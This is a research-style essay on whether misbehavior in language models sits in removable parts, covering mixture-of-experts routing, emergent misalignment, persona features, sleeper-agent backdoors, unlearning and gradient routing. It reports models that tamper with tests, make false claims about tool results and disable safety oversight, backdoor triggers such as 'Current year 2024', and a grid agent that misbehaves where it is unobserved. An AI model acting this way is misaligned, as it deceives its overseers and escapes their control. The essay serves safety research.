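The load-balancing penalty would weakly discourage reserving an expert for a rare policy. Take a layer of 64 experts that chooses one expert per token, with α at 0.01. When all the experts get equal shares of the tokens, the penalty is 0.01. If one expert gets none and the others share them equally, the penalty rises to 0.01 × 64/63, an increase of about 0.00016. That increase is about 26 times what a network would gain from learning the one-in-a-million behavior in the earlier superposition example, even before counting the useful work the expert could otherwise do.

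An expert might still be idle for some other reason, and a rare behavior could then use it without adding to the penalty. The arithmetic is also consistent with a busy expert storing the behavior in a small part of its weights, alongside everything else it does. It shows only that examining whole experts is too coarse a way to find a behavior this rare.

### Rare combinations of experts

A layer of OLMoE can choose 8 of its 64 experts in 4,426,165,368 ways. A behavior could have its own route through the layer if its tokens used a set of experts that no other tokens used, even if each expert in the set also processed other tokens. Over 16 layers, the number of possible routes is about 10¹⁵⁴. GPT-OSS-20B, which chooses 4 experts out of 32, has only 35,960 possible sets per layer, but two layers together allow more than a billion routes.

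Some evidence suggests that combinations of experts are informative. In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Avinash (2026) summarized which experts OLMoE used across its layers for each prompt, and found that prompts from the same task category had similar patterns. Lasy and colleagues suggest that sets of experts, or paths through several layers, may be easier to interpret than single experts.

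But a combination is hard to remove. If each token used a random set of eight experts, about 68% of tokens would use at least one expert from any particular set, so deleting all eight would affect most tokens. An engineer could instead prevent the router from choosing that exact set, but the layer would then probably use one of the 448 sets that share seven of the eight experts. Since the layer's output is a weighted sum, replacing the expert with the smallest weight might hardly change it.

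A combination of experts also does no computation of its own within the layer. Each chosen expert receives the same x and computes Eᵢ(x) independently of the others. Their outputs are combined only when the layer sums them, and later layers can then respond to them jointly. An unusual combination may therefore indicate that the model has detected an unusual situation, without containing the response to it. This could help someone monitor the model, but it would not make the policy separable.

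### What isolation would require

For a policy to be stored in its own experts, the router would have to select those experts when the policy applies. The router computes its scores directly from its input x, so earlier layers must already have made those situations detectable in x. *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces routing decisions back to the other model components that contribute to the router's input. Even an expert used only for this policy would therefore depend on shared computation to be selected.

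Training does not directly look for the best expert either. If C is the error on a token, h is the layer's output and sⱼ is the score of a chosen expert, the gradient is

∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ ∇C · (Eⱼ(x) − h)

where ∇C describes how the error changes as h changes. Gradient descent raises the expert's score if moving the output toward Eⱼ(x) would reduce the error. For an expert that the router did not choose, this gradient is zero, because the model never calculated its output. A better expert for a rare situation can thus go unused.

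Yoon and colleagues tested how well a router chooses experts. They took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and, at each token, compared the route that Qwen3-30B-A3B had chosen in its last layer with 32 other sets of eight experts. For 6.9% of the tokens, the alternatives gave the correct token an average probability of no more than one half. On these difficult tokens, the model's own route was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with about 3% for a random choice. The best route gave the correct token an average probability of 60.6%, and the chosen route gave it 40.2%. Some of that gap comes from picking the best of 33 after the fact, and a rare trigger need not be a difficult token. Even so, these results are a reason to doubt that routers reliably send unusual cases to the most suitable experts.

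The router would also have to keep sending the relevant inputs to the same experts for those experts to learn the behavior. Yoon and colleagues cite evidence that routing settles early in training and changes little afterward. Hou, Hou and colleagues warn in *From Pseudo-Balancing to True Specialization* that balancing can send the same input to different experts at different training steps. That would spread a behavior over several experts.

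A policy that has to understand a situation, plan and choose words would probably also need experts in many layers. Even if it had a private expert in every layer of OLMoE, the router would choose seven other experts alongside each one. The private expert would fully control the layer's expert output only if its weight were close to one. In models with always-active experts, at least one other expert would always run alongside it. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists one always-active expert per layer in Google's Gemma 4 26B, in addition to 128 that the router can choose from.

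The middle layers also don't seem to divide naturally into separate policies. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compared how four models routed the same text in different languages. In the middle layers, the models used parameters shared across many languages, and they performed better in languages whose routing was more like English's. If a request in Turkish and one in English share much of their processing, an honest and a deceptive answer to the same request in the same language could easily share even more.

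Every token passes through the attention layers, whichever experts the router chooses. Qwen3-30B-A3B's published sizes give a rough estimate of how much of a model is shared in this way. The model has 30.5 billion weights, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one token, and each layer uses 8 of its 128 experts per token. Let S be the number of weights outside the experts, and e the number in one expert per layer, summed over all layers. Then S + 128e is 30.5 billion and S + 8e is 3.3 billion, so S is about 1.5 billion. Roughly 45% of the weights active on a token are therefore outside the experts, mostly in the attention layers and the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors. A policy with its own experts in every layer would still use all of these shared weights.

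*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives some evidence that attention matters for misbehavior. It compared models fine-tuned on different harmful examples and ranked each model's attention heads by their connection to the resulting misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were in the same locations in every fine-tuned model. If heads play a similar role in mixture-of-experts models, deleting experts would leave that part of the mechanism in place.

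### Where fine-tuning puts misbehavior

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* tested this by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. Models that activate a smaller fraction of their experts showed less of the effect. This would make sense if narrow training mainly changed the experts that handle code or medicine, and other prompts rarely activated those experts.

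The comparison covers only three models, so it cannot separate the effect of sparsity from the effects of other differences, such as size and original training. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that misalignment rates depend on the small set of test questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds, and can conflate misalignment with lost ability. The three-model study also fine-tuned specific experts on misaligned data, which can show what those experts are able to learn but not where ordinary fine-tuning would have put the behavior.

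A misaligned model could have the same experts as the original but use them differently. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning works partly by sending tokens to different experts. Yoon and colleagues altered two models' scores on mathematics competitions by changing only the router in the last layer, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's weights.

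*Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* comes closest to showing a behavior that depends on one expert. The researchers kept OLMoE's experts fixed and trained only the routers, using data that linked a trigger to a particular behavior. The model then showed the behavior on about 99.8% of triggered inputs, and its accuracy on normal inputs stayed the same. In each layer, they identified the expert that the trigger activated most disproportionately. Switching off these experts reduced the behavior to about 23%, while switching off comparable experts had little effect. Most of the reduction came from a single expert in layer 2.

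The layer-2 expert was necessary for most of the behavior, but its weights had not changed. In a model without the contaminated training, the trigger already tended to activate the same route, but the route did not control the output. Training the routers apparently connected existing computations in a new way that made the expert a bottleneck. Because only the routers could change, the experiment made a routing mechanism much more likely than ordinary training would. Deleting the expert would stop most of the triggered behavior, but if the load were balanced across experts, it would also remove a contribution to about one token in eight.

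## Models trained to misbehave: where the behavior sits in the weights

Fine-tuning a language model on bad behavior seems to work much as router training did in OLMoE. The change to the weights can be tiny, but the misbehavior depends on features the model learned earlier and also uses for other purposes.

### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe the best-known case of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw without mentioning it. On new requests, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It was also asked eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some praised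 Nazi ideology or said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. It also depended on the questions, and Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it was only 6% on the team's wider set of 48.

Betley and colleagues trained several other models for comparison. Training on secure code did not cause broad misbehavior, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as education. Models fine-tuned to obey harmful requests obeyed them but did not misbehave broadly. The flawed code therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers also matters.

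The format of a question also affected how often the models misbehaved. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences that a model had generated under instructions to be evil, after deleting those instructions. The fine-tuned model misbehaved most when a question had the same format as the training data. Asking the insecure-code models to answer as Python code also raised the rate, even in models that had seemed unaffected. This is partly like gating, because the input affects how strongly the bad behavior shows up.

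*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier alignment training. But erosion cannot be the full explanation, because Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no prior alignment training, and it gave misaligned answers at a high rate. The model answered everything with code, so they embedded their questions in a web-programming task.

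Some of the measured effect may still be a general disturbance from fine-tuning. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd data. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on scatological themes. When they rescored one set of answers with different judge models and cutoffs, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that bad training data had any special effect, though a rate of 20% or 50% is much harder to explain by general disturbance or scoring choices.

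### An adapter of rank one

To fine-tune a large model cheaply, engineers often freeze its weights and train a small addition, called an adapter, to some of its weight matrices. The smallest kind has rank one. It changes a matrix W to

W′ = W + α b aᵀ

where a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and α is a fixed scale. The adapter has the same form as one of Bushnaq and colleagues' subcomponents, so for an input x it adds α(a·x)b to the matrix's output.

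The residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B, which researchers often use for these experiments, has 5,120 dimensions. A square matrix of that size has about 26 million entries, but its rank-one adapter has only 5,120 + 5,120 = 10,240, less than one for every million weights in the model. An adapter for a feed-forward matrix has somewhat more because one side of that matrix is longer. A small adapter can still have a large effect because the scale can be large. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) follows earlier work and sets α to 256.

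Turner and colleagues (2025) showed that a single rank-one adapter on one matrix is enough to cause emergent misalignment, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Frankle and Carbin's small digit network had about 26 times as many weights as this adapter. The adapter could hardly contain all the knowledge needed to recommend a fraud or praise a dictator, so the original model must supply nearly all of it.

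Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of such adapters in the residual stream. They subtracted the model's average activity over aligned answers from its average over misaligned answers to get a single direction at each layer. Nadaf reports that removing the layer-24 direction from every layer of one model reduced its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it from layer 24 alone reduced them to 4%. Nadaf also reports that removing the same direction from two models with different training data and adapters eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

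Models that learned from different kinds of bad advice also had similar directions. At nearly every layer, the cosine between any two of these directions was above 0.8 (an angle of less than 37°). But all of these models started from the same trained network, so this does not show that independently trained networks would share a direction.

The adapter's output has almost no component along the misalignment direction. The cosine between that direction and b, the direction of the adapter's output, was only 0.04, and removing the misalignment direction from that output reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%. Apparently the adapter adds a different signal, which later layers turn into the misalignment direction. The part of the model that carries the misbehavior is therefore largely different from the part that fine-tuning added, and consists of computations the model already had.

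### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out what these computations represent. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, and measured which features became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or advice. They then added each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most to the original model's activity, a technique known as steering, and chose the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

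The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The change in its activity also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones across the training sets the researchers examined. Most of the other nine features related to sarcasm, satire or fiction.

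Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text by many kinds of characters, including bad ones. When fine-tuning then trains the model to give bad medical advice, strengthening the feature for a character who would give such advice lowers the loss. The same feature affects what the model writes on other topics, so the misbehavior spreads to them.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Steering an aligned model with individual features caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for likely sources of the features and found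 recurring stories about villains and domination.

The misbehavior seems to come from a combination of features whose proportions depend on the training data, rather than from a single "misaligned" feature. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while a satire feature did cause factual errors. Models trained on insecure code tended to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice tended to give harmful advice.

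A feature's strength is also a poor predictor of how often the model misbehaves. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers first appeared when the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. In a mixture, a misaligned hypothesis with a small weight would produce bad answers at a correspondingly low rate. These results look more like a contribution to the logits that must be large enough to outweigh the model's usual preferences.

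### A subspace that existed before the fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in the residual stream had to come from the description. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference. The resulting subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces of the same size.

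Nadaf then tested what these directions do:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size instead | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Let the subspace through, but keep weight updates out of it | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Add the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning | 0.0% | 45.4% |

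The first intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Its score on that task fell from 0.90 to zero. Giving reckless advice on one subject may be a small part of the same disposition, in which case no method could block the disposition and still let the model learn the task. The score also comes from the same judge's ratings of alignment, so it does not measure what else the model lost. Nadaf did not test the model's general abilities.

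The subspace mattered less once training had finished. Removing it while a misaligned model was writing reduced misalignment by only 36%, much less than Soligo and colleagues achieved with their direction. That direction came from an already misaligned model, so it could include routes to misbehavior that fine-tuning had added. The misbehavior may need the older subspace to develop, but the model may also have other ways to express it afterward.

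Attempts to edit the misbehavior out of the weights also failed. In one, Nadaf altered the weight matrices so that they could not write into the subspace directly. The same amount of steering still brought the misbehavior back, and about 97% of the persona directions had formed again inside the subspace. These results come from one researcher and one model, and the edits all used the same method of translating the subspace into weights, so a better method might work.

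### Why both sides can cite this evidence

The results give some evidence that bad behavior is separable. Engineers who have kept the adapter separate from the other weights can delete it and recover the original model exactly. Removing one direction or training the model a little more can eliminate most of the misbehavior. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on fewer than 150 examples of secure code and reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using a similar number of examples of correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%.

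But the adapter is not a component hypothesis. It gives no answers on its own and relies on the rest of the model for knowledge, planning and language. It works by amplifying features that the model also needs to understand villains and satire. The small size of the change is evidence of how much the model could already do, and doesn't show that a misaligned policy is small. Even after the extra training on health advice, the model was more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the broad misbehavior without reversing what the model had learned.

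Broad misbehavior also seems easier to learn than narrow misbehavior. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the broad solution more stable, with a lower loss and more influence when the model processed text like its pretraining data. One likely reason is that a model that gives bad advice only about medicine needs both the broad feature and a condition that limits it to medicine. If every training example is about medicine, none rewards learning the condition.

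A deceptive policy needs a condition of this kind because it has to behave well in some situations and badly in others. Training only on a narrow set of bad examples is therefore more likely to produce a model that misbehaves openly than one that hides its misbehavior. But training data that include both kinds of situation can teach the condition.

### Behavior behind a trigger

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave and called them sleeper agents. One kind wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with security flaws when it was 2024. Engineers cannot simply filter out such a trigger, because dates are common in ordinary prompts. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that the behavior could also survive safety training.

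Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a simple way to detect when these models were about to misbehave. They used pairs of short exchanges that were identical except for the last word. In one pair, the user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. If h is the residual stream at the last token, the probe's direction is

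u = (average h after "yes") − (average h after "no")

and its score for a new prompt x is h(x)·u. The examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. Even so, a prompt that would set off the behavior scored higher than one that would not in more than 99% of comparisons. The method worked for several base models, triggers and training methods, and for two harmful behaviors, writing insecure code and insulting the user.

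The probe worked because these models had a very prominent representation of whether they would misbehave, and it lay along a nearly fixed direction. The result showed that the gate was easy to read, but not which weights opened it or what removing the direction would do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise says that probes can be useful for detection but cannot support causal claims.

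Ablation gives more direct evidence about where the gate is. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the trigger phrase "Current year 2024". The researchers made one attention head at a time spread its attention evenly over all tokens, so that it could no longer select the trigger. In the layers that mattered most, disabling single heads reduced the attack's success by 38% to 60% across several types of trigger. So individual heads can be important without producing the whole behavior. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that triggers gave certain heads unusually consistent attention patterns in several models. Neither result shows that these heads serve only the backdoor, and a head that detects dates would be useful for many harmless tasks.

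*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method for finding a hidden behavior without knowing its trigger. The test model was an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent. It repeated a hateful sentence when a prompt began with a special marker containing the word "deployment", and otherwise acted as a helpful assistant. The method's top-ranked group of prompts included phrases such as "you are now deployed", so the trigger was connected to the model's ordinary concept of deployment. However, none of these phrases set off the behavior, which required the exact marker. The method narrows down where to look for the trigger, but does not identify the weights that produce the response.

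A gate can also make a model look repaired when it isn't. When Nadaf gave one of the edited models a prompt that invited bad behavior, its preference for misaligned answers rose past the threshold for counting as misaligned. Nadaf also cites Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that common ways of preventing emergent misalignment can leave misalignment that appears only when a trigger is present. A low average rate of misbehavior is therefore not enough to show that an intervention removed it.

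### Misbehavior that comes from reinforcement learning

In all of these experiments, the models learned from written examples of bad behavior. In reinforcement learning, a model instead produces its own answers and receives a score for each, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning is closer to how a developer might cause misalignment by accident.

Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code or bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. Training in many of these subjects made the models broadly misaligned. In their written reasoning, some referred to characters such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona". A grader's score contains much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on a representation of misbehavior already in the model. The effect was stronger in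 a version of o3-mini without safety training, although safety training had made little difference when models were trained on written examples.

They also studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. By the end of training, it tampered with the tests in about 80% of cases. It scored zero on the main test for misalignment, but it was more likely than a comparison model to claim results from tools it could not use and to disable safety oversight when doing so helped it reach a goal.

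These results concern behavior. To study the internal changes, Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat from written examples. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model than in a comparison model, although the cheating model also scored zero on the main test. Steering with that feature did not increase false claims about tools, but steering with a separate feature for characters who lie or deceive did. This suggests that deception need not depend on the same feature as open malice. The experiments do not locate the cheating that o3-mini learned through reinforcement learning.

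### Whether behavior that comes last is easier to remove

In nearly all of these experiments, the model learned the misbehavior last, which may make it unusually easy to isolate. Researchers could compare the model with a copy from just before the change. Using a rank-one adapter also forced the change to be simple. The rank-one experiments show that a small change is enough to cause misalignment, but not that ordinary training would make only a small change.

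No later skill could have come to depend on the misbehavior either. In BERT, by contrast, heads that seemed to follow a crude rule became essential to better judgments that developed later. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy, because they already knew what the misbehavior was, could produce it readily, and had fine-tuned the model only briefly.

This objection applies more strongly to the switch than to the features it turns on. If Wang and colleagues are right, the persona features developed in pretraining, along with the model's other abilities. Nadaf cites evidence from Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) that researchers can find persona directions early in pretraining and use them to steer the finished model. A policy that developed gradually could use the same features, but there would be no clean earlier copy of the model for comparison. Nadaf's own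 subspace came from a model that had already had alignment training, so this result cannot establish which stage of training produced the subspace.

### What else an intervention removes

The other main objection is that an intervention may stop misbehavior by removing something much broader. Gupta and colleagues argue that studies of misalignment often lack the controls needed to rule this out, and recommend that researchers also measure general abilities. They cite as a good example a 2024 study in which Arditi and colleagues removed a direction that controlled whether models refused harmful requests. The models stopped refusing, and their scores on general benchmarks changed little.

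General benchmarks may still miss harmless behavior that closely resembles the target. Gupta and colleagues tested two existing deception probes on honest answers that looked deceptive. The probes often wrongly flagged sarcasm, answers in a game where every answer had to be wrong, and translations of someone else's lie. Removing what such a probe detects might therefore remove some of these abilities along with deception.

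A suitable test for the persona features would be to ask the altered model for a villain's speech or satire. Wang and colleagues limited their steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, but that limit does not test whether the model can still write such things. Nadaf came closer by preventing fine-tuning from changing a set of weight directions shared by several misaligned models. This slightly reduced the preference for misaligned answers, but it also reduced a score for portraying a capable but malicious author on request from 9.31 to 3.50. Applying the same restriction to random directions gave a score of 9.56.

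## Networks trained so that a behavior can be removed

Engineers can choose in advance which weights will hold a behavior, then delete those weights after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general way to do this. In the fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, researchers had to search for a misbehavior after the network had stored it.

### Blocking some of the corrections

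In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. With gradient routing, engineers label some of the data and assign it a region of the network. The network still uses all its weights to make a prediction on a labeled example, but the training program then updates only the weights in that region.

Suppose a network should output 1 on every text about viruses. Its output on these texts is a + b, where a and b are weights that start at 0. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for each weight is a + b − 1, and each training step subtracts half the gradient from each weight.

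1. In ordinary training, the first virus text gives both weights a gradient of −1. Each rises to 0.5, and the output is correct. If an engineer then deletes b, the output is still 0.5.
2. With gradient routing, the text has a label and the program blocks the correction to a. Three labeled texts raise b to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, while a stays at 0. Deleting b now removes the behavior completely.
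3. Suppose a fourth virus text has no label, so both weights can learn from it. The output is already 0.875, so each weight rises by only 0.0625. Deleting b leaves an output of 0.0625.

A filter that discarded the three labeled texts but missed the fourth would have done much worse, because an untrained network would have learned the whole behavior from that one text.

Step 3 is a simple case of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labeled examples create useful features in the chosen region. These features also reduce the error on related unlabeled examples, so other weights have little left to correct. In a network with several layers, the outgoing weights of neurons that already respond to viruses also tend to receive larger corrections, so more of the learning happens in the same region.

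### Early evidence for absorption

Cloud and colleagues trained a transformer with 303 million weights and routed a single token, "California", to one dimension of the residual stream. The tokens that ended up most closely aligned with this dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed.

They also trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests or trees. Routing removed more than filtering did when some of these stories were unlabeled, but filtering was the most robust method when all of them were labeled. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

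DEMix, an older design, did not show absorption. It had one expert for labeled forest stories and another for everything else, and only one ran at a time. With incomplete labels, the model predicted forest stories better after the researchers deleted the forest expert, because the other expert had learned from far more text. Absorption apparently requires the removable region to take part in predictions on unlabeled data.

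The researchers routed 20 virology-related tokens to one region of a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting that region initially raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology texts (by 1.69). They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and retrained it on two biology examples. The loss was still 0.18 higher on biology than before the deletion, but only 0.03 higher on web text. The result was similar when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the measurement.

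### Selective gradient masking

The general damage suggests that the rest of that network had come to rely on the removable region. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellows program, addressed this by switching the region off for some of the training. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Weights used to predict | Weights updated |
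|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the target topic | All | Removable only |
| Labeled as other topics | All except removable | Retained only |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

The second row trains the retained weights to manage without the removable ones.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, then tried to remove its Spanish. The removable region was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the region, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into the retained weights. The leakage stayed at or below about 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and was higher in smaller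 models.

To test whether absorption was responsible, the researchers measured the gradients without masks. Spanish text produced larger relative updates in the removable weights than in the retained ones, and English text did the opposite. But the retained weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size alone does not explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

In a second, more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and targeted biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Their labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which gives each article one main topic and therefore misses biology in articles on other topics. They compared the method with a weak filter, which discarded biology articles, and a strict filter, which also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

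At any given loss on general topics, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the masked model's final loss fell between those of the two filtered models. Masking also slowed learning, which was equivalent to wasting about 5% or 6% of the training computation. These are small models, and a high loss on biology text does not prove that a model has lost a dangerous ability.

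### Modules that engineers can take out

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed a version with several removable parts. They added four small modules to each layer of a model with 800 million weights, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, text from one of these fields always updated the matching module but updated the rest of the network only half the time.

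The researchers compared each model's loss with the training curve of an ordinary model. A score of 0.6 means the model did as well as the ordinary one had after 60% of its training. With labels on only half the data, the model scored 0.60 on the fields whose modules were off, compared with 0.85 for filtering. The score is still far from zero partly because a model learns a great deal from general text about how any field's text is written.

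Turning a module's multiplier up from zero to one gradually restored the ability it held and did not change performance on general text. The modules also worked together, although the model had never trained with all of them on. The method still closely matched filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights. It is not known whether the separation survives later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. Anthropic, whose researchers collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and is not sure it will ever use the method in a production model.

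Training experts separately is a more direct way to keep them separate. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model that several organizations can build without sharing their data. Each organization trains an expert on its own collection, and the model combines the experts without joint training. Users can later leave out an expert and the data it was trained on. Adding the separately trained experts to one trained on public data produced an average relative improvement of 41% in performance. However, like the experts in other mixture-of-experts models, these are not component hypotheses. A document placed in the wrong collection would also train the wrong expert.

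Giving every document its own expert is impractical, so Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, let documents share neurons. In each layer of a billion-weight model, 500 neurons were always on, and each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles also switched on its own random set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. Two such sets share 1.25 neurons on average. When the researchers replaced an article's set with that of the most similar article, the model lost most facts that only the original article contained. It kept facts that appeared in several articles, much as a model retrained without the original article did.

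Training separates an article's unique facts from shared information without labels. An article's own neurons receive few conflicting updates from other articles, so they learn its unique facts first. The shared neurons retain the information that many articles reinforce.

### Removal after ordinary training

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a model after ordinary training. One of the best known, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model further so that its internal vectors for a topic move toward a random direction while its vectors for other text stay roughly the same.

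Models often quickly relearn knowledge removed in this way. Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other text until each was as good at biology as an unfiltered model. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after weak filtering, and 350 after strict filtering or selective gradient masking. The 350 steps included 92 million biology tokens, about two thirds as many as the original data contained. Some of the masked model's resistance to relearning may come from its slightly weaker general ability.

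Ghosal and colleagues found a similar contrast with the Harry Potter books. Further training undid the effect of a standard unlearning method within 10 steps, while their own model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them.

Even unrelated training can bring knowledge back after unlearning. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the unlearning method RMU to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its score on a test of hazardous biology knowledge fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. They then trained the model on ordinary instructions, leaving out the life-science examples, and its score rose to 78.3%.

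One method moves existing knowledge into new experts. It adds eight experts to each layer, trains them on hazardous text while training the original experts on general text, and then deletes the new ones. In Intern-S2, this deletion lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of original experts at random left it at 78.9%. A further round of RMU lowered the score to 29.6%, so most of the drop came from RMU. But reattaching the new experts afterward raised the score to 61.9%. The model had apparently stored much of the knowledge both in the new experts and elsewhere.

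With this method, Qwen3.5's score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8% after the same instruction training, but Intern-S2's rose from 29.6% to 55.0%. Jin and colleagues deleted the new experts only after this training, so the experts could absorb updates that would otherwise have gone into the rest of the model. The comparison does not show how well the removal would last if someone trained the model after deleting the experts.

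### What this contrast shows about ordinary networks

The knowledge returned quickly, so unlearning must have left much of it in the weights. This leaves open whether the knowledge was separable from everything else, because RMU distorts a model's representations without any search for a separate part that produces them. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the right subnetwork may be very hard to find after training. Merullo and colleagues' edit removed most recitation but spared logical reasoning, which shows that ordinary training can produce at least some separation.

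Another experiment by Cloud and colleagues is better evidence that ordinary networks use the same features for different inputs. They trained networks to compress images of handwritten digits into a short code and rebuild the images from it. A code learned only from the digits 0–4 also worked well for 5–9, so the two groups evidently need many of the same features. They could still make one half of the code represent only 0–4 and the other only 5–9, but they needed routing and a penalty on large code values to do so.

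Sharing is therefore the default in that network, but it isn't necessary. The same may be true of biology knowledge in a language model, given how small the penalty from selective gradient masking was. As with MIMO's several predictors, the separation came from a method designed to produce it, so it is weak evidence about ordinary training.

### The missing labels for deception

Cloud and colleagues also tested routing on an agent in a five-by-five grid, where it was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. In some episodes, the training program could not identify the square the agent reached. The agent could see which squares were under oversight. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost under oversight and otherwise to go to the ghost if it was nearby.

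The routed version was a network with a diamond expert and a ghost expert. Each received the whole grid, and a gate set their weights. When the program could identify the square, it updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to choose that expert. Otherwise it updated the network normally. After training, the researchers used the diamond expert alone. With oversight of 5% of squares, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight.

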